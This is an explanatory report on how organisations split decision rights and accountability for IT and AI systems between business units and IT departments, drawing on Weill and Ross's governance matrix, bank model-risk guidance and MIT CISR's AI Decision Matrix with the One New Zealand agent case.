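# How business and IT departments divide responsibility for AI decisions

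## How companies divided IT decisions before AI

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who chooses its uses, who builds and runs the systems, who accepts the risk and who answers when something goes wrong. Most large companies and public bodies divide these responsibilities between business units, which serve customers or run functions such as claims, marketing or finance, and the IT department, which runs shared technology, normally under a chief information officer (CIO). Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, were already writing about this division when it concerned ordinary business software, and people who now write about AI have adopted much of their vocabulary.

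An insurer's claims department might want an AI system that reads incoming claims, pays the simple ones and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The claims managers know what a doubtful claim looks like and will have to live with the results. The IT staff know whether the claims data are good enough, how the system would connect to the payment software and what it would cost to keep running. Different people may be responsible for approving the system, for building or buying it, and for explaining to the board or a regulator why it turned down valid claims for six months before anyone noticed.

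A decision right is the authority to make a given type of decision. An input right is the right to be consulted on a decision that someone else makes. For example, if the claims director must ask for the CIO's opinion but may overrule it, the CIO holds an input right. Accountability is the duty to answer for a result, and a person can have it without holding the matching decision right.

*Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004) distinguishes IT governance from management. Governance determines who makes each type of decision, who has input and how these people answer for their part, while management is making the particular decisions. For example, executives are governing when they rule that claims directors may approve systems up to a certain price after consulting the CIO. A claims director who then approves a claims system is managing. Peter Weill, who directed a research centre on information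 systems at MIT, took the idea from finance, where a chief financial officer does not sign every cheque but does design the rules on who may commit money. Every organisation has IT governance in this sense, even if nobody deliberately designed it.

The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Governance of IT for the organization* (2024), makes a similar distinction between governance and management, but is mainly for governing bodies such as boards. These bodies keep ultimate accountability for the whole organisation however much they delegate. The standard defines governance as a "human-based system comprising directing, overseeing and accountability", and management as the work of meeting the organisation's objectives within the authority that governance establishes. It sets out principles but does not prescribe which executive should decide what. For that, most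 readers still use the scheme that Weill developed with his MIT colleague Jeanne Ross.

### The matrix

Weill and Ross grouped the hundreds of choices that managers make about technology into five types of decision. IT principles are high-level statements about how the business uses IT; an insurer might rule that every customer should see one record of all their policies. IT architecture is the set of technical rules for data, technology and applications that follows from these principles. Infrastructure strategies concern shared services, such as the network, the help desk and common databases. Business application needs are a unit's specifications for what a piece of software should do, and would include the claims department's request. Investment and prioritisation covers how much to spend, on which projects, and how to justify them.

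For each type of decision, they sorted the people who could hold the right to decide into six governance archetypes, most with names from politics. In a business monarchy, senior business executives decide as a group for the whole enterprise. The group may include the CIO, as at the financial company State Street, but IT executives cannot act alone. In an IT monarchy, IT executives decide alone. At the parcel company UPS, a committee of senior IT managers makes the strategic decisions that affect architecture. The chemicals company DuPont has a more elaborate version, in which architects from every region and business unit propose rules, and the corporate CIO and the CIOs of the largest units check that the rules make sense for the business and then enforce them.

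In a feudal arrangement, the head of each business unit, region or function makes the IT decisions for that domain. *Six IT Decisions Your IT People Shouldn't Make* (Ross and Weill, 2002) describes how Delta Air Lines drifted into something like this in the 1990s. The airline had outsourced its corporate IT, and its units disliked the service and built their own systems. Eventually, an employee checking which gate a plane would arrive at could get 17 different answers, depending on the system. Anarchy is the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with individuals or very small groups choosing for themselves. For example, an underwriter might run a whole portfolio from a spreadsheet that nobody else has seen. Weill found that few companies officially permitted anarchy, and those that did used it where customers needed a very fast response.

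The two remaining archetypes are easy to confuse because both involve several parties. A federal arrangement must include at least two levels of the business, such as head office and the units. IT people may take part but cannot replace either level. One pharmaceutical company bought a single software package for the whole enterprise, kept a small set of common data definitions, and had a central team help each region configure the rest to suit itself. An IT duopoly has exactly two sides, IT executives and one business group. Corporate IT might agree with the claims division on what that division gets, then talk separately with marketing. At Campbell Soup and Marriott, CIOs inside the business units hold these conversations.

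Weill thought the federal form was the hardest to work with. Corporate and unit leaders want different things, bonuses usually depend on the unit's results, and people argue about whether head office charges fairly for shared services. A duopoly avoids much of this because only two parties have to agree. But a series of two-party agreements is expensive to run and works poorly for decisions that affect the whole organisation.

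An enterprise can use a different archetype for each decision, and the archetype for input can differ from the one for the decision itself. The matrix lists the five decisions across the top, each with a column for input rights and one for decision rights, and the six archetypes down the side. Decision rights alone allow 6⁵ = 7,776 patterns. The scheme took a few years to reach this form. An earlier working paper with almost the same title, Weill and Woodham's *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, had four decisions and four archetypes. It had no duopoly and only one kind of monarchy, and it did not treat application needs as a separate decision.

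### Who held the rights in 256 enterprises

In 2002 the MIT centre surveyed 256 enterprises in 23 countries, all with more than one business unit. More than 95% of the people who answered were CIOs. Some 46% of the enterprises were in the Americas, 43% in Europe and 11% in Asia and the Pacific; manufacturing, government and financial services were the biggest groups. Most of the respondents belonged to a membership programme of the advisory firm Gartner, so the sample leans towards organisations that took IT management seriously enough to pay for advice on it. Weill's percentages for decision rights were these:

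| Who decides | Principles | Architecture | Infrastructure | Application needs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business monarchy | 27 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| IT monarchy | 18 | 73 | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Feudal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Federal | 14 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| IT duopoly | 36 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| Anarchy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

IT executives alone decided architecture in 73% of the enterprises and infrastructure in 59%, but investment in only 9%. Weill thinks business managers leave architecture to IT because they feel unqualified, uninterested or unneeded. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since those managers did not fill in the questionnaire. Business units can still influence decisions under an IT monarchy, where IT executives decide alone. At Johnson & Johnson, the health care company, a central unit provides the infrastructure but has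 to sell its services to the operating companies, so it pays close attention to what they ask for.

Companies used business monarchies, duopolies and federal arrangements in almost equal numbers to decide IT spending. IT executives made these decisions alone in 9% of companies. Weill took this as a sign that executives had come to see IT spending as a set of business trade-offs about which processes to support.

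Application needs were the odd one out. In 18% of the enterprises, about 46 of them, each business unit decided for itself what software it needed, and for no other decision did the feudal share go above 3%. Even so, federal arrangements and duopolies were both more common than leaving units alone. (Weill's prose puts duopolies at over a third for all three of the business-oriented decisions. His table has 36, 27 and 30%, and the table is the safer guide.)

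IT executives were certain to take part in a decision only when an IT monarchy or a duopoly made it. Together, those two arrangements accounted for 88% of enterprises for architecture and 82% for infrastructure, but 39% for investment and 35% for application needs. These are minimum figures, because CIOs may also have sat on many of the business monarchies and federal committees. Even so, the old boundary appears roughly where one would expect it, between the technical base and what people used it for.

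Input rights varied much less than decision rights. More than 80% of the enterprises used a federal model for input on principles, application needs and investment (93% for investment), compared with 59% for infrastructure and 46% for architecture. Companies consulted widely but decided in small groups, which differed from one decision to the next. The claims department in a typical company in 2002 would have been consulted on nearly everything. It would have helped decide what its own software should do, but had less influence over the budget and hardly any over the technical standards the software had to meet.

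### State Street, cell by cell

State Street holds and administers assets for investment funds, pension funds and other institutions. In March 2003 it had $7.9 trillion in custody and more than 20,000 employees. According to the MIT case study *State Street Corporation*, it spent 20 to 25% of its operating expenses on technology but had no companywide IT budget until the early 2000s. Until then, the business units made almost all the IT spending decisions, an arrangement close to the feudal type.

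David Spina became chief executive of State Street in January 2001, during a long fall in share prices. Through a programme called "One State Street", Spina wanted clients to deal with a single company and never notice its internal boundaries. The CIO saw that this could not work while each unit bought its own technology, and the company changed who made which IT decisions.

Input on IT principles is federal. It comes from the CIO's staff, the business leaders, the wider IT organisation and the IT Leadership Group, which includes all the senior IT managers from head office and the business units. An IT Executive Committee makes the decision. Its members are the chief operating officer, the chief administrative officer, the CIO and the heads of the business units. This arrangement is a business monarchy in which the CIO is an equal member.

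Architecture is an IT monarchy. The CIO's staff, the IT Leadership Group and an Office of Architecture both supply the input and make the decision, with no business leader listed for either. But the architects work from written principles that tie technical choices to the business, so the executives' earlier decision limits what they can decide.

For infrastructure decisions, business leaders at State Street again have input, alongside the Office of Architecture and the IT organisation, and the CIO's staff and the IT Leadership Group decide. A unit head can argue for a particular shared database, but those two groups can reject it. State Street changed its past practice most in this area, because a single view of each client depended on infrastructure that the units had to share.

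Input and decisions on application needs both follow the duopoly pattern. The Executive Committee and the companywide budget process provide input, and business-unit leaders decide together with the IT people who work inside the units and those who run shared services. Investment follows the same pattern as principles. The Executive Committee decides, with input from IT leaders, the budget process, the charges for internal services, and a system that tracks how projects use IT staff and money. The committee meets every two months and combines the units' separate requests into one budget.

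Weill and Ross separated decisions about which applications a business needs from decisions about funding them, and the State Street example shows why. A unit there could agree with the IT staff on exactly the application it needed and still fail to get money for it, because a different body made the funding decisions. The unit heads also sat on that body, but there they had to weigh their own projects against everyone else's.

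Weill gives only thin evidence that the new arrangement worked, and he calls it early. Project managers said architecture reviews revealed technical problems sooner, and the company saved money by consolidating its infrastructure, though he doesn't say how much. State Street later faced a harder test of the arrangement when it bought a business from Deutsche Bank and had to decide whether to keep or retire more than 900 inherited applications. In *Higher Power*, the trade magazine CIO credited the governance process with guiding those choices.

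### Structures, processes and relations

Researchers usually sort mechanisms like those named in State Street's cells into structures, processes and relations between people. Structures are standing bodies and posts, such as the Executive Committee or a CIO inside a business unit. Processes are routines for making and checking decisions. At UPS, for example, a business manager who wants an exception to the company's technical standards writes one page, and so does the architect. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the architecture committee, then the CIO, then the executive committee. UPS keeps a list of approved exceptions and reviews it to decide whether to rebuild any of them to the standard. Relations concern whether business and IT staff talk, understand each other's work and trust one another. Peterson (2004) reports that Johnson & Johnson was spending millions a year on IT while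 business executives went without the information they needed. One executive recalled that nobody was talking to anybody else because nobody had ever asked them to. *Introduction to the Minitrack "IT Governance and its Mechanisms"* (De Haes, Huygh and Joshi, 2026) still defines IT governance by processes, structures and relational mechanisms, which together should produce business value and business-IT alignment, the fit between business and IT in strategy, structure and working relations. The conference track it introduces has run since 2002.

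### Did the pattern affect performance?

Weill measured performance in two ways. One was a governance score. Each CIO rated four objectives for importance on a scale from 1 to 5: cost-effective use of IT, and effective use of IT for asset utilisation, for growth and for business flexibility. The CIO then rated, again from 1 to 5, how far governance had contributed to success on each. With $w_i$ for importance and $s_i$ for success, the score is

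$$G = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} 5 w_i}$$

If a CIO rates the importance of the four objectives 5, 5, 3 and 2, and success in meeting them 4, 3, 3 and 5, the enterprise scores 100 × 54/75 = 72. Scores can range from 20 to 100. The 256 enterprises averaged 69, and the top third scored above 74.

High-scoring companies typically used duopolies for decisions about IT principles and investment. Federal decision-making was associated with lower scores on every decision except application needs, which Weill attributed to slowness and to compromises that everyone likes but that don't meet anyone's needs. The poorer performers typically used feudal control for application needs.

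Three overall patterns scored best. In the first, IT and business leaders share decisions on principles and investment, IT alone decides architecture and infrastructure, and application needs are federal. In the second, IT still decides architecture and infrastructure, but it shares principles and application needs with business leaders, and senior business executives decide investment. The third is far more centralised, with senior business executives deciding everything except application needs. Weill thought it suited companies with a single business unit, a pressing need to cut costs or a merger in progress.

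Weill also compared financial performance, using three-year averages of profit, revenue growth and return on assets relative to the industry average for the 117 enterprises with shares on US exchanges. Leaders on growth decentralised by placing IT staff in the operating units, often letting those units control their own IT investment, and accepting several architectures at once. Senior business executives still set the principles, which tended to favour innovation over standardisation. Leaders on profit centralised, with business executives deciding principles, architecture and investment and enforcing standards strictly. Leaders on asset utilisation used duopolies for all five decisions.

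UPS and FedEx, which Ross and Weill had described two years earlier, fit the contrast between growth and profit. Each spent about $1 billion a year on IT, although FedEx was only two-thirds the size of UPS. UPS ran a centralised, standardised system that gave dependable service at low cost. FedEx spent more for its size on a decentralised system that let it respond to different groups of customers. Both did well, and Ross and Weill credited the match between spending and strategy. The growth and profit result is one piece of evidence in a literature on when to centralise that predates this survey.

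The governance score may be biased because it is based on CIOs' opinions of arrangements they helped design and have to work under. Duopolies guarantee the CIO a seat, while federal committees may outnumber the CIO or leave IT out altogether. CIOs might therefore find duopolies effective and federal committees slow for reasons that have little to do with the enterprise as a whole. The survey can't rule this out because it asked almost nobody else.

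The same problem affects the survey's best-known number. On average, the CIOs reported that 38% of their senior management colleagues could accurately describe how the company governed IT. Of everything Weill tested, this share had the strongest correlation with the governance score. It was about 50% in the better-scoring half of the sample and under 30% in poorer performers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance* gives the average as one in three senior managers, from a study of almost 300 enterprises. The figure is a useful warning that rules will not do much if two-thirds of the people who must follow them don't know them. But the same CIO both estimated what colleagues knew and graded the governance. A CIO who thinks well of the arrangements will tend to rate both generously, and the correlation would appear even if colleagues' knowledge made no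 difference.

Weill responds that the score also correlates with financial results, which come from company accounts. This helps but is not enough, because CIOs of profitable companies may judge everything around them more kindly. The financial patterns are also weak because Weill tested each archetype separately for each decision. Six archetypes, five decisions and three measures make up to 90 combinations, and at a 5% threshold chance alone would produce four or five apparent findings. He admits that three of the correlations were weaker than the usual standard for exploratory work. He also says that he claims no causality, that many other things affect profit and that the patterns are only indicative.

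A company's results could easily shape how it governs IT, rather than the reverse. A company whose sales are rising fast may let its units buy their own systems because nobody has time to standardise them, and a company in a mature industry may centralise because cutting costs is the only way left to raise profit.

The later survey falls well short of supporting Weill and Woodham's statement that an effective governance structure is the single most important predictor of value from IT. It also can't show that governance raised profits, though Weill reports that, among firms with the same strategy, those with above-average governance were more than 20% more profitable than those with poor governance. The survey is much stronger evidence of who held which decision rights. CIOs are well placed to report that, and even if they overstate their own role a little, that wouldn't explain a gap as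 wide as the one between 73% and 9%.

### Accountability without the matching right

The matrix has a column for input and a column for decisions but none for accountability, although Weill's definition of governance includes it. Ross and Weill had addressed accountability in their 2002 article, written for senior executives who complained that they spent heavily on IT and got little back. They listed six questions that executives should not leave to the IT function: how much to spend, which business processes should get the money, which capabilities the whole company should share, how good the service has to be, which security and privacy risks to accept, and whom to blame when a project fails.

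Ross and Weill divided accountability for IT projects between the IT function and a business executive, whom they call a sponsor. The IT function is accountable for delivering systems on time, within budget and in usable condition. The sponsor is accountable for the benefits, and needs the authority to assign people and money to the project and enough time to oversee it. Ross and Weill reasoned that a new system creates value only when people change how they work, and that only business managers can make that change. They describe a midsize manufacturer that saw no effect from an expensive system for running its operations until a new chief executive reorganised the company's processes around it. The chief executive credited the reorganisation with the first profit in five years.

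At Partners HealthCare, a group of Boston hospitals and clinics, practising physicians in management posts took responsibility for a new medical records system. They had to spend valuable time typing notes into an imperfect tool, report its faults and persuade colleagues to join. These cases were chosen to make a point, but the division is clear enough to use. For the insurer's claims system, IT would answer for late or unreliable software, and a claims executive would answer if the system worked as designed but didn't improve claims handling.

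People can be held accountable for IT decisions they did not make. Grover, Henry and Thatcher (2007) measured this gap between decision rights and accountability in *Fix IT-Business Relationships Through Better Decision Rights*. They asked 89 senior IT executives about six types of decision: strategic vision, architecture, investment, infrastructure, application development and outsourcing. For each type, the executives divided 100 points for decision rights among IT management, top management, business units, IT units and vendors, then divided another 100 points for accountability among the same groups. If an executive gave IT management 30 points for decision rights and 50 for accountability, the gap would be 20. They also asked seven questions about how well IT management and top management got on.

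On average, IT management had more accountability than authority for all six types of decision. The gaps were large for strategic vision and investment, where they were associated with worse relations between the CIO and the rest of the top team. Relations were better where top managers carried more of the accountability, so Grover and colleagues advised that an executive committee that decides on investment should also have to review how the investment turned out. For infrastructure and outsourcing, they recommended giving IT management more authority, since the IT executives seemed to regard these as their own field.

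The executives surveyed were judging their own treatment, and few people in any department think they get too little blame. The researchers concede this bias but reply that the executives' perceptions are what damages the relationship. That is a fair point about the relationship, but it does not establish that the executives really carried more blame than authority. Business-unit heads might have given similar answers to the same questions.

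Application development, which includes requests like the claims department's, differed from the rest. The gap between rights and accountability was moderate and did little harm to relations with top management. Relations improved when top managers took on more accountability. Grover and colleagues suspect this is because IT staff have to coordinate users in units they have no authority over and are easy to blame when a project fails. They recommend that IT management, the business units and top management govern applications together. Their example is a large financial services company where steering committees of IT and business-unit managers oversee development, and top managers take part in all the committees' major decisions.

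## Which AI decisions need an owner, and who takes each one

In the older arrangement, a business department such as claims specified what its software should do, the IT function delivered it, and a business executive answered for the benefits. AI systems require further decisions because nobody can specify in advance everything they will do, and because they may work less well over time after release. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into nine stages, from the "value proposition", when an organisation works out whether AI would improve how it already makes decisions, to monitoring. Five of the stages concern data, modelling and checks on the model. Managers who are dividing up authority can treat much of that work as two or three decisions, but they also have to settle how much the system may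 do alone, when to change it and when to switch it off.

### Nine decisions and what each side knows

Somebody first has to choose a use for AI and define it as a problem that a model can solve. Business staff know which part of the work is slow, how serious a mistake would be and which unusual cases come up regularly. IT staff know whether a model could plausibly do the job, whether another department already has one, and whether a few simple rules would do instead. The problem is easy to define badly if either side works alone. For example, a hospital that wants fewer missed appointments could ask a model to predict which patients will miss one, or which patients would come only if somebody phoned them. Both predictions are sensible, but they pick out different patients, and receptionists need the second to decide whom to call.

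The data decision covers which records the model learns from, how to label them, and which records it can use once it is running. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that a team can make this decision without noticing, by accepting choices that someone else made earlier. Business staff know how the records were created. They may remember that one branch codes every difficult case as "other", or that a year of refusals followed a policy the company later dropped. IT staff know where the records are, how many are missing, and whether a field that looks useful in the archive will still be blank when the live system needs it. A company that buys a ready-made language model can't choose its training data, but it still has to choose which internal documents the model can access.

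The next decision is which model or vendor to use, including whether to train a model, buy a finished product or pay for access to someone else's general model. IT staff can compare cost and security and judge how hard it would be to leave the supplier. But one model may catch more fraud while another accuses fewer honest customers, and choosing between them takes business knowledge. Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, note that developers typically optimise a model for a single measure, such as the share of correct decisions. A data scientist who picks that measure is making a business decision, even if no one in the business unit realises it.

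Architecture covers how the system connects to the company's other software, what it may read and write, and what records it keeps. IT staff have most of the relevant knowledge. Schneider and colleagues, for example, recommend separate infrastructure for development, testing and live use, so that an experiment that runs out of memory does not take down a service customers use and fewer people can reach sensitive data. The business unit mainly contributes by saying how long it could work without the system.

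The degree of autonomy is how much the system may do without a person. A medical system might suggest a treatment and leave the choice to a doctor, or it might decide on the treatment without review. Most arrangements fall between these, and a person has to review cases that exceed a set sum of money or are of a certain type. Business staff know how much harm a wrong action would do and whether anyone could undo it, while IT staff know how often the system errs in tests, whether its permissions actually limit what it can do, and how fast somebody could stop it.

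Releasing a system means deciding whether it is good enough to use, and for which cases. Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks that the system works as intended, from validation, which checks that it meets the thresholds for use. IT staff can do most of the testing and judge whether the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle. They cannot set the thresholds alone, because a 3% error rate might be fine for sorting emails but intolerable for medical scans.

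After release, somebody has to decide what to watch and when to step in. Schneider and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's training data can go out of date. In real drift, the right answer changes, for example because a new regulation makes a once-legal action illegal. In virtual drift, the cases change, as when younger people start to use a system designed for adults. Business staff will usually hear of a new regulation first. IT staff may notice a change in the cases sooner, because they can compare incoming data with the training data every night.

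An AI system can change through retraining on newer records, a new vendor version or a new use. IT staff can tell what is different and which tests to repeat, but they find it harder to judge whether a new use is the same task. For example, a model that predicts which customers will pay late may not be good at identifying which customers should have a higher credit limit.

Deciding to retire an AI model also requires knowledge from both the business unit and IT. The business unit knows whether it still employs people who could do the work by hand. IT staff know which other systems use the model or its output and would fail if it were shut down.

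### What the older scheme leaves out

Weill and Ross's five types of IT decision cover part of this list. Choosing a use falls under application needs and investment, architecture is on both lists, and a shared model could count as infrastructure. Training data, autonomy, monitoring and change have no obvious place in their scheme. This mattered little in 2002, when a business unit specified what a program should do, programmers wrote it, and it behaved the same way until someone rewrote it. If the program paid an invoice twice, either the specification or the code was wrong, and someone could check which.

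*Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (Schmitt, 2024, revised 2026) argues that three properties of AI break this pattern. On this account, earlier business technologies, such as cloud computing or large software packages that link a company's finance, stock and personnel records, carried out logic that people had specified. AI systems produce predictions, recommendations and actions whose content nobody specified, so some of the organisation's judgement moves into the software.

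When a model helps decide on a loan, a job candidate or a course of treatment, knowing who operated the system is not enough to establish who answers for the decision. The people who built the model, chose its training data, designed the setting in which it works, and accepted or overrode its output all had a part. Schmitt calls this property "distributed accountability for judgment". The old division between IT and a business sponsor worked because whether a system ran as specified and whether it brought the benefits were separate questions. If a model wrongly turns people down, IT can say that the model met its accuracy target, and the business unit can say that it followed the model's score.

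Another is "upstream governance". With earlier technologies, governance mainly covered access, data flows and service levels once a system was in place. With AI, an organisation also has to govern training and configuration, which means knowing what data the model learned from, what objective its developers gave it, what biases it has and under what conditions its performance gets worse. Schmitt thinks companies should no longer leave these matters to IT as technical detail, because these choices shape what the company will later do and have to defend.

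The remaining property is "non-stationarity", meaning that the system's performance changes after release because the world changes, different cases come in, and users adapt to the system. A single decision at the start, like an architecture rule or a signature on a project plan, cannot deal with these changes.

Schmitt thinks existing departments could handle any one of these properties if it occurred without the others. A legal or risk department could deal with scattered accountability if it were only a question of compliance. The CIO could settle the training choices once if nothing changed afterwards, and engineers could watch a drifting system if nobody's loan depended on it. The difficulty arises when all three properties occur together, which is Schmitt's explanation for why some companies appoint chief AI officers. This argument is theoretical, and Schmitt's data don't test it because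 they come largely from job titles, which don't show how strongly a company's AI has each property.

### Credit scoring had these properties first

Banks offer a way to check the claim, because they have long used models to make judgements about people. A credit scoring model turns an applicant's history into a number that ranks the risk of default. In May 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote to their chief executives about these models, noting that the first were more than fifty years old (OCC, 1997).

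All three properties appear in that letter. The OCC told banks to revalidate their models regularly and to act when performance deteriorated, for example by managing the cut-off score or developing a new model. Such deterioration is a result of non-stationarity, which can affect even a scorecard that learns nothing new, because the applicants can change. The OCC also warned against models with inputs that might discriminate, and against applying a model to products or regions it was not developed for. It expected managers to read reports on overrides, cases where staff went against the score, because examiners had found banks with too many.

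Rules on how lenders could build these models already existed too. US lenders could consider an applicant's age only in a scoring system that met four conditions (Federal Reserve, 2010). They had to build the system from data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people within a reasonable period, have a legitimate business purpose, use accepted statistical methods, and revalidate the system periodically. These rules were in effect upstream governance. The Federal Reserve also observed in a report on scoring that many loan officers who weighed applications themselves took a statistically derived credit score into account, so even their judgement was often shared.

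So the three properties are not new. Schmitt's contrast between AI and earlier technology holds for cloud computing and company-wide software packages, but not for everything earlier. Schmitt defines AI broadly enough to include conventional machine learning and even rule-based logic, and the first example of scattered accountability is granting credit, so credit-scoring models arguably count as AI. The three properties are better understood as belonging to any system, old or new, that learns a judgement from data. More departments now have such systems. A marketing or personnel department that adopts a model has the same problem that lenders had, but usually has no equivalent of the bank examiner who asks to see the overrides.

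This also suggests that organisations can extend their existing rules. Schüll (2025) argues in *Organizing, Designing, and Governing Information Systems in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that organisations first need to get the basics of IT management in order, while accepting that AI makes new demands, such as dealing with behaviour that developers did not foresee. Schüll and co-authors developed a step-by-step method for turning existing governance frameworks into AI governance.

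Banks went through something similar, and their current guidance shows the result. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), withdrew the 1997 letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that good development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Model users supply the business context and may help developers with the tests, and business managers question the method when results surprise them. The regulators recommend that banks identify who is responsible for each main activity from development to monitoring, but they do not say which department those people should come from. A bank will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators also excluded generative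 AI and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with limited human involvement) because these are new and changing fast, so the sector with the longest experience of all three properties has no ready rules for the systems that companies are now most eager to buy.

### Frameworks that assign roles

Schneider and colleagues tried to build a framework that any company could use. They searched journals from 2011 to May 2021, found only 30 suitable articles among 1,627 hits, and filled the gaps with a looser search that included technical papers on machine learning. They divide AI governance into governance of data, models and systems. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as the screens people use or an emergency switch. Companies already had rules for data and systems, so the new part was model governance, which covers the model itself and the fairly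 small amount of code that trains, evaluates and tests it.

For each of these, a company can use the three kinds of mechanism that researchers had described for IT: structures, processes and relations between people. Schneider and colleagues found plenty of work on testing but very little on who should do what, so they make their own proposals, which they say nobody has yet verified. They suggest that people other than the developers should test a model, as in ordinary software, and that a company might appoint an AI risk manager who can veto a release.

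Their framework still does not separate a claims department from an IT department, because its dimension for who takes part distinguishes only projects, whole firms and groups of firms. The proposals would fit a tester who works for the CIO or one who works for the business unit. The difference matters because a tester in IT may not recognise a badly handled claim, while a tester in the claims department may have a manager who wants the system released quickly.

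Kuehnert and colleagues come closer to naming people. They collected 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, templates and software that tests for bias, and sorted them by the stage they address and by six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that someone had tried them out, even counting hypothetical case studies. Of those 82, 60% dealt with statistical modelling, but only 27% with monitoring, 23% with deployment and 17% with the value proposition. Developers could use 78% of them in their work, and leaders 18%.

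There are thus many tools for decisions that technical staff would take anyway, but few for those that business managers have to commit to. A count of published tools is a weak guide to what companies do, since much of their practice never reaches a journal. It does suggest that a claims director looking for a tested method of deciding whether to use AI at all will find few to choose from.

The six roles also cut across departments. "Leaders" include both top executives and heads of units, so the CIO and the claims director fall in the same group. "Designers" include domain and compliance experts, who would usually work in business departments, and AI designers, who might not. The grouping works well for helping each person find a suitable tool, which is what Kuehnert and colleagues intended. A company that used it to assign decisions would still have to settle disagreements between the CIO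 and the claims director on its own.

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, Beulen and Dans (2026) interviewed 23 chief data officers, the executives in charge of a company's data, or people with equivalent jobs, between February and April 2025. The interviewees agreed that the "model owner" belongs in the business. This is a senior manager who oversees a model's development, validation, maintenance and access, usually alongside many other duties. "Model stewards" do the daily work, and two interviewees said data scientists had worked well in that job. At one organisation that had not yet formalised the owner's role, setting priorities took longer and the data scientists did not have enough to do.

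Three of the 23 would rather centralise ownership, two under an AI officer or similar and one under risk management. Beulen and Dans consider this an option where business leaders are not capable of the job. In September 2025 they also ran a workshop on AI agents in Lausanne with 31 European chief data officers. The participants rated five items on a scale from 1 to 7. Greater business involvement in setting and monitoring an agent's key parameters had the highest average, 5.8, followed by more work on looking after models and data, at 5.4.

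These opinions come only from chief data officers. The researchers drew their interviewees from their own professional network, and one of the two researchers is also a chief data officer. Chief data officers who say that business units should own the models are also saying that somebody else should answer for them. Business managers might have said the reverse, but the researchers didn't ask them. The split is also vague about day-to-day accountability, where it matters most. Beulen and Dans give this accountability to the owner, although the steward works on the model every day and would see it go wrong.

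### Ambiguity, risk and the choice between people and AI

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) comes from MIT CISR, the centre that produced the 2002 survey, and Weill is again among the researchers. Its "AI Decision Matrix" draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The matrix sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when data clearly determine the answer, and high when several readings are reasonable. Risk is low when a mistake does little damage and people can reverse it.

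The researchers also divide each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, its limits and what counts as success. Acting includes gathering information, weighing options, authorising a step and carrying it out. Learning means following the results, making sure somebody answers for them, and improving the way the company decides next time. People and AI take different shares of these activities in each of the four types of decision:

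| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People set it in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the risk tolerance and limits | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to modify the AI |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together, as the work goes on | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams who use the AI |
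| Strategic | High | High | A human executive sponsor | People, with support from AI | The executive sponsor |

MIT CISR illustrates all four with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Building a list of customers for a marketing campaign is routine. An agent turns the marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time to build a list by 60%, and marketing staff still check the list before a campaign starts. Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan is consequential. The company's leaders ruled that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used that rule to decide which steps an agent could take alone. New agents start with small groups of customers.

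Inventing campaign ideas is exploratory, since staff can reject a bad slogan before anyone sees it. Balancing demand and capacity in the phone network is strategic. AI agents analyse the network data and recommend how to manage power use, but people decide, because reliability, cost and customer experience conflict.

An AI use can change type without anybody rewriting the software from scratch. One New Zealand's marketing teams began with agents that drafted content, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR counts this as a shift from exploratory to strategic use. The company then needs to reconsider who is responsible for the result, which it will do only if somebody notices the shift.

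The sorting is useful, but there is little evidence yet that companies that follow it do better. The interviewees were executives describing their own organisations, and the posts MIT CISR lists are mostly central: CIOs, chief AI and data officers, chief governance officers and heads of strategy. The One New Zealand case rests partly on an interview with the company's chief AI and data officer and on material the company approved. On the project page *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, MIT CISR describes the evidence on dividing decisions between agents and people as limited, which is why it is looking for more companies to interview.

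### One New Zealand's own division

The matrix divides work between people and AI but doesn't specify departments. A "process owner" or "risk owner" could be a claims manager or an IT manager, so two companies could fill in the matrix identically and still have different disputes. One New Zealand settled the division between departments separately, through its organisational structure.

Its business units own the framing of each AI use case, a specific application of AI to one task. A centre of excellence, a central team for AI and data, owns the data foundations, the architecture and the delivery of the systems. All units use one data platform, and a shared software layer coordinates agents across the company. Each agent must have a named business owner before it goes into use. The owner is accountable for the agent's outcomes and for learning from them, and monitors its performance, refines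 the data, tests accuracy and improves the agent.

An agent's owner has a broader role than the sponsor that Ross and Weill described in 2002. A sponsor answered for the benefits of a project, which eventually ends, while an agent's owner has a continuing job that partly requires technical skills few finance or marketing managers have. One New Zealand split this job for an agent that reconciles financial records. The chief financial officer was the accountable owner, while a finance leader who understood AI and worked inside the AI and data team developed the agent and looked after it day to day with the engineers. MIT CISR says the arrangement reduced coordination work and sped up progress, but gives no figures.

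This arrangement is close to the owner and steward that the chief data officers described, except that the steward came from finance. It depends on someone who knows both accounting and AI and has the trust of both sides. A company with more than fifty agents needs many such people.

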